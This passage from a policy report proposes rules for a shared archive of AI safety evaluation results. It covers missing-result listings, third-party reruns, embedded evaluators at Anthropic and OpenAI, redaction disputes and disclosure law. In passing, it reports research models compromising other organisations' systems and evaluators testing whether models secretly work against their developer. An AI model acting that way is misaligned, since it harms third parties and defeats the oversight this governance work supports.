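The archive could list every core test under each developer's name, including those with no result, and show a count such as "3 of 5 submitted" at the top of the page. Readers who overlook a missing number would notice the count. A developer that withheld a result would also find it harder to pass for one that had never run the test, because everyone would know which results were due.

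Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from a research centre that rates companies' openness, similarly prints a score of 0 for OpenAI's disclosure of how it acquires training data, next to the company's own wording. A Future of Life Institute (2025) questionnaire has a box for companies that commissioned no outside testing before a release, so they have to state this openly. The rules for medical laboratories are harsher, and a laboratory that fails to take part in a round normally gets a score of zero.

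An AI archive should mark a missing result "not submitted" and give the due date and a reason from a fixed list. A zero would be misleading, because it would look like a perfect result on a test of misbehaviour. Some companies would give an innocent reason, such as a shortage of staff, so the archive should show how often each company has given that reason. A company that never agreed to take part may object to being listed, so its entry should state only what the archive can prove, which is that the model is on sale and no result has arrived.

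### Runs by a third party

If an independent organisation runs the test, the developer can't discard bad runs or report only the best one. But the developer can still supply a version of the model other than the one it sells, restrict the tools or give the tester too little time. OpenAI said in its answers to the questionnaire that outside testers of its model o3 had received both early versions and the final launch candidates. An archive could also have the tester check whether the weights it tested have the same hash as the released model's weights.

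The closest precedent for a round that covers several companies is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR published one report covering all the companies. METR designed the exercise to run periodically, whether or not a company was about to release a model.

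Outsiders need this kind of access because some of the worst behaviour happens before release. Holz's *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for disclosing that research models had compromised other organisations' systems. But nobody outside the companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified those incidents. The double-blind pilot suggests that outsiders could test such models without receiving their weights, though so far only on a small scale.

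### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR was starting to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR sent six people and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

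OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them published their terms: Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes further details in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Work | Company's control over publication | What the evaluator may reveal about it |
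|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments | Can require redactions but can't veto a report | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depend on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer (six people, four months) | Can request redaction of confidential facts, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions limit the conclusions |
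| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests (six weeks) | Can request redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and any effect on conclusions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Can redact confidential information | Terms not announced in the same detail |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Can redact confidential information | Terms not announced in the same detail |

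OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Under a further restriction, Apollo Research's staff can publish what an OpenAI employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, they may report the refusal.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, but it will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of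 the OpenAI Foundation's board. At least one body outside the company's management will therefore see findings withheld from the public.

Control over publication was contentious from the start. Two days before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets.

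METR's first large report on Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

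Anthropic allowed an unwelcome conclusion to appear. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The chair of a British parliamentary committee then asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused to supply the unredacted report or the missing information (White, 2026). White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

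Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that giving evaluators access does not by itself produce useful results. METR had unusually good access, yet readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust. The evaluators' tasks also differ so much that their reports can't be compared, so readers can't tell from METR's findings on the speed of research at Anthropic whether OpenAI is more or less risky. Evaluators could help with both problems by running the same core tests at every company and filing the results in the shared schema. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face similarly said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

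### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, had set out what it wanted before either programme began. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, has five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent, with full editorial control and no payment that depends on their findings.
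2. Each company takes in several organisations with different expertise, and they may report disagreements.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Redactions are time-limited and protect only critical interests in intellectual property, privacy, customers' information, security and public safety.
4. Companies may not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive them.
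5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

The programmes meet some of these conditions. For example, Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and OpenAI has four evaluators. The programmes fall furthest short on the third and fifth conditions, because OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove non-public information of any kind and decides whether to give Transluce more access.

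In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the employment check in AEF-1, the Forum's detailed standard, misses evaluators' recent jobs at the company and pending offers from it. An evaluator may also go easy on a company for fear of not being invited back. An archive could reduce this fear by assigning evaluators and paying them from a common fund, so that developers could not choose lenient ones.

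Someone also has to judge whether redactions are fair. In March, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, suggests a more formal process in which companies would file the complete report confidentially with a regulator and an adjudicator would settle disputes. An adjudicator is better placed than an evaluator to overrule the company, because the evaluator depends on the company for access.

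### Delayed or anonymous results

A company may submit a bad result more readily if it can fix the fault before the public sees it. Security researchers often allow such a delay. Google's Project Zero, for instance, normally gives a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. A delay would also answer the argument that details of an unreleased model would help rivals. But companies might extend the delay until the results no longer mattered. The American law on clinical trials lets sponsors postpone results for an unapproved product, often by up to two years, and most AI models would be obsolete after that long.

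An AI archive could allow one delay of up to 90 days in publishing a result, and show publicly that the result was pending. For internal-only models, which Transluce can't publish about, the result could become public when the model is released or after six months, whichever comes first.

Anonymity is another way to encourage companies to take part. The international standard for laboratory comparisons, ISO/IEC 17043, requires organisers to keep participants' identities confidential unless the participants waive this, and a typical report identifies each laboratory only by a code. This works when many laboratories take part. There are so few frontier AI companies that readers could probably match an anonymous score to one in a system card. If they couldn't, the company would feel no pressure to improve. Anonymous results are useful mainly for totals, such as "three of eight unreleased models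 attacked a system without permission".

### What the law requires

A legal duty to disclose can reach companies that would never do so voluntarily, but it fails if they can decide for themselves whether it applies. New York City requires employers to publish audits of certain automated hiring tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology says in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that the law appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers have wide discretion over whether their tools count. A missing audit could therefore mean either a violation or an exempt tool, which makes it as ambiguous as a missing AI score.

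The main AI laws leave developers similar freedom over which tests to run.

| | Evaluations | Serious incidents |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Full report to the EU's AI Office before release; a public summary where necessary | Initial report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments at release | To the state within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
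| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | To the state within 72 hours |

The EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. The code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, does not define the word. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Its useful rule on redactions requires developers to describe and justify what they remove, as far as they safely can, and to keep the complete text for five years. The RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

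None of the three requires a common test or a common format for results. The EU code has a standard form, but the form covers facts such as a model's size, training and energy use. The AI Act does require developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools", so European regulators could require common tests later. Khan notes that the EU code, state laws and federal testing arrangements in the United States do not share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats.

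Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the three main proposals are the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations. Those evaluations might lead to common tests, but none of the proposals would require developers to deposit results in a shared archive.

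Khan thinks Congress could set up transparency reports faster than any other part of a federal framework, because templates already exist. The law would need to specify the fields, how often companies must report and where they file. An archive with a published schema could supply all three, so the law would only have to require developers to submit to it.

### A minimum set of rules

The following set is an illustration. It combines the rules because each has a gap that another can fill.

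1. A developer submits all five core results for every configuration that needs a full run.
2. It registers each run before receiving the quarter's new items, and submits every attempt within seven days.
3. The archive lists missing results under the developer's name, with the due date and the stated reason.
4. An independent body repeats one run in five, chosen at random, and checks that the model is the one the developer named.
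5. A developer may delay a result once, by up to 90 days, and the archive shows the delay. Results for internal-only models may wait until release or for six months, whichever comes first.
6. An adjudicator sees every redaction and can reverse it. Redactions expire after a year unless the adjudicator renews them.
7. Public buyers purchase only models with complete records.

The seventh rule gives AI companies a reason to follow the others. Medical journals could make researchers register their trials because researchers needed to publish, and governments are large enough customers to have some of the same influence over AI companies.

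### Two objections

Strict rules may drive developers away. A company that would have shared three good results may share nothing if it also has to share two bad ones. In the example at the start of this section, stricter rules might raise the burden of publishing from 15 points to 20, which would increase the share of silent companies from 30% to 40%. If the rules also penalised silence by 10 points, the share would fall to 20%. The objection is therefore strong where nobody penalises silence, but much weaker once a large customer or a regulator does. Outsiders can also run the public tests on an absent company's released models. Organisers who at first have no customer or regulator behind them could postpone the independent repeats, the most intrusive rule. They should still require registration and the list of blanks from the beginning, because companies used to choosing what to submit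 would resist both later.

The other objection is that rules favour large companies. Khan warns that audits and evaluations before release can act as a "tollbooth" for start-ups entering the frontier tier. Two compliance staff at $250,000 each would cost 0.05% of revenue at a company that earns $1 billion a year, and 5% at one that earns $10 million. SB 53 deals with this by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. An archive could use a similar revenue threshold for fees and paperwork, but it should not exempt small companies from the tests, because they can also release dangerous models. The independent body could run the core tests for companies below the threshold and charge the common fund.

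### Checking a submission for gaps

An outsider could use this checklist, also an illustration, to judge whether a submission is complete. If there is a problem in any of the first four rows, readers should not rely on the score until the developer has explained the problem. Problems in the other rows affect how much weight the score deserves.

| Question | Where to look | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
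| Are all five core results there? | Results page | A blank past its due date |
| Did the developer register before it received the items? | Time stamps | Registration after the items went out |
| Does every registered run have a result? | Register | An abandoned run, especially just before a successful one |
| Do the completed and excluded attempts add up to the number planned? | Record | Missing attempts, or exclusions without a reason |
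| Is the tested model the one on sale? | Hash of the weights, as checked by the independent body | A mismatch, or no outside check |
| Are there results with and without safeguards? | Record | Only the more flattering of the two |
| Has anyone independent repeated the run? | Linked records | Repeats that are worse on average |
| What did the developer redact? | Adjudicator's list | Conclusions that depend on hidden evidence |
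| Did it refuse evaluators any access? | Evaluators' reports | Refusals that concern the same subject |
| Does it sell models that are not in the archive? | Its price list | A popular model with no entry |
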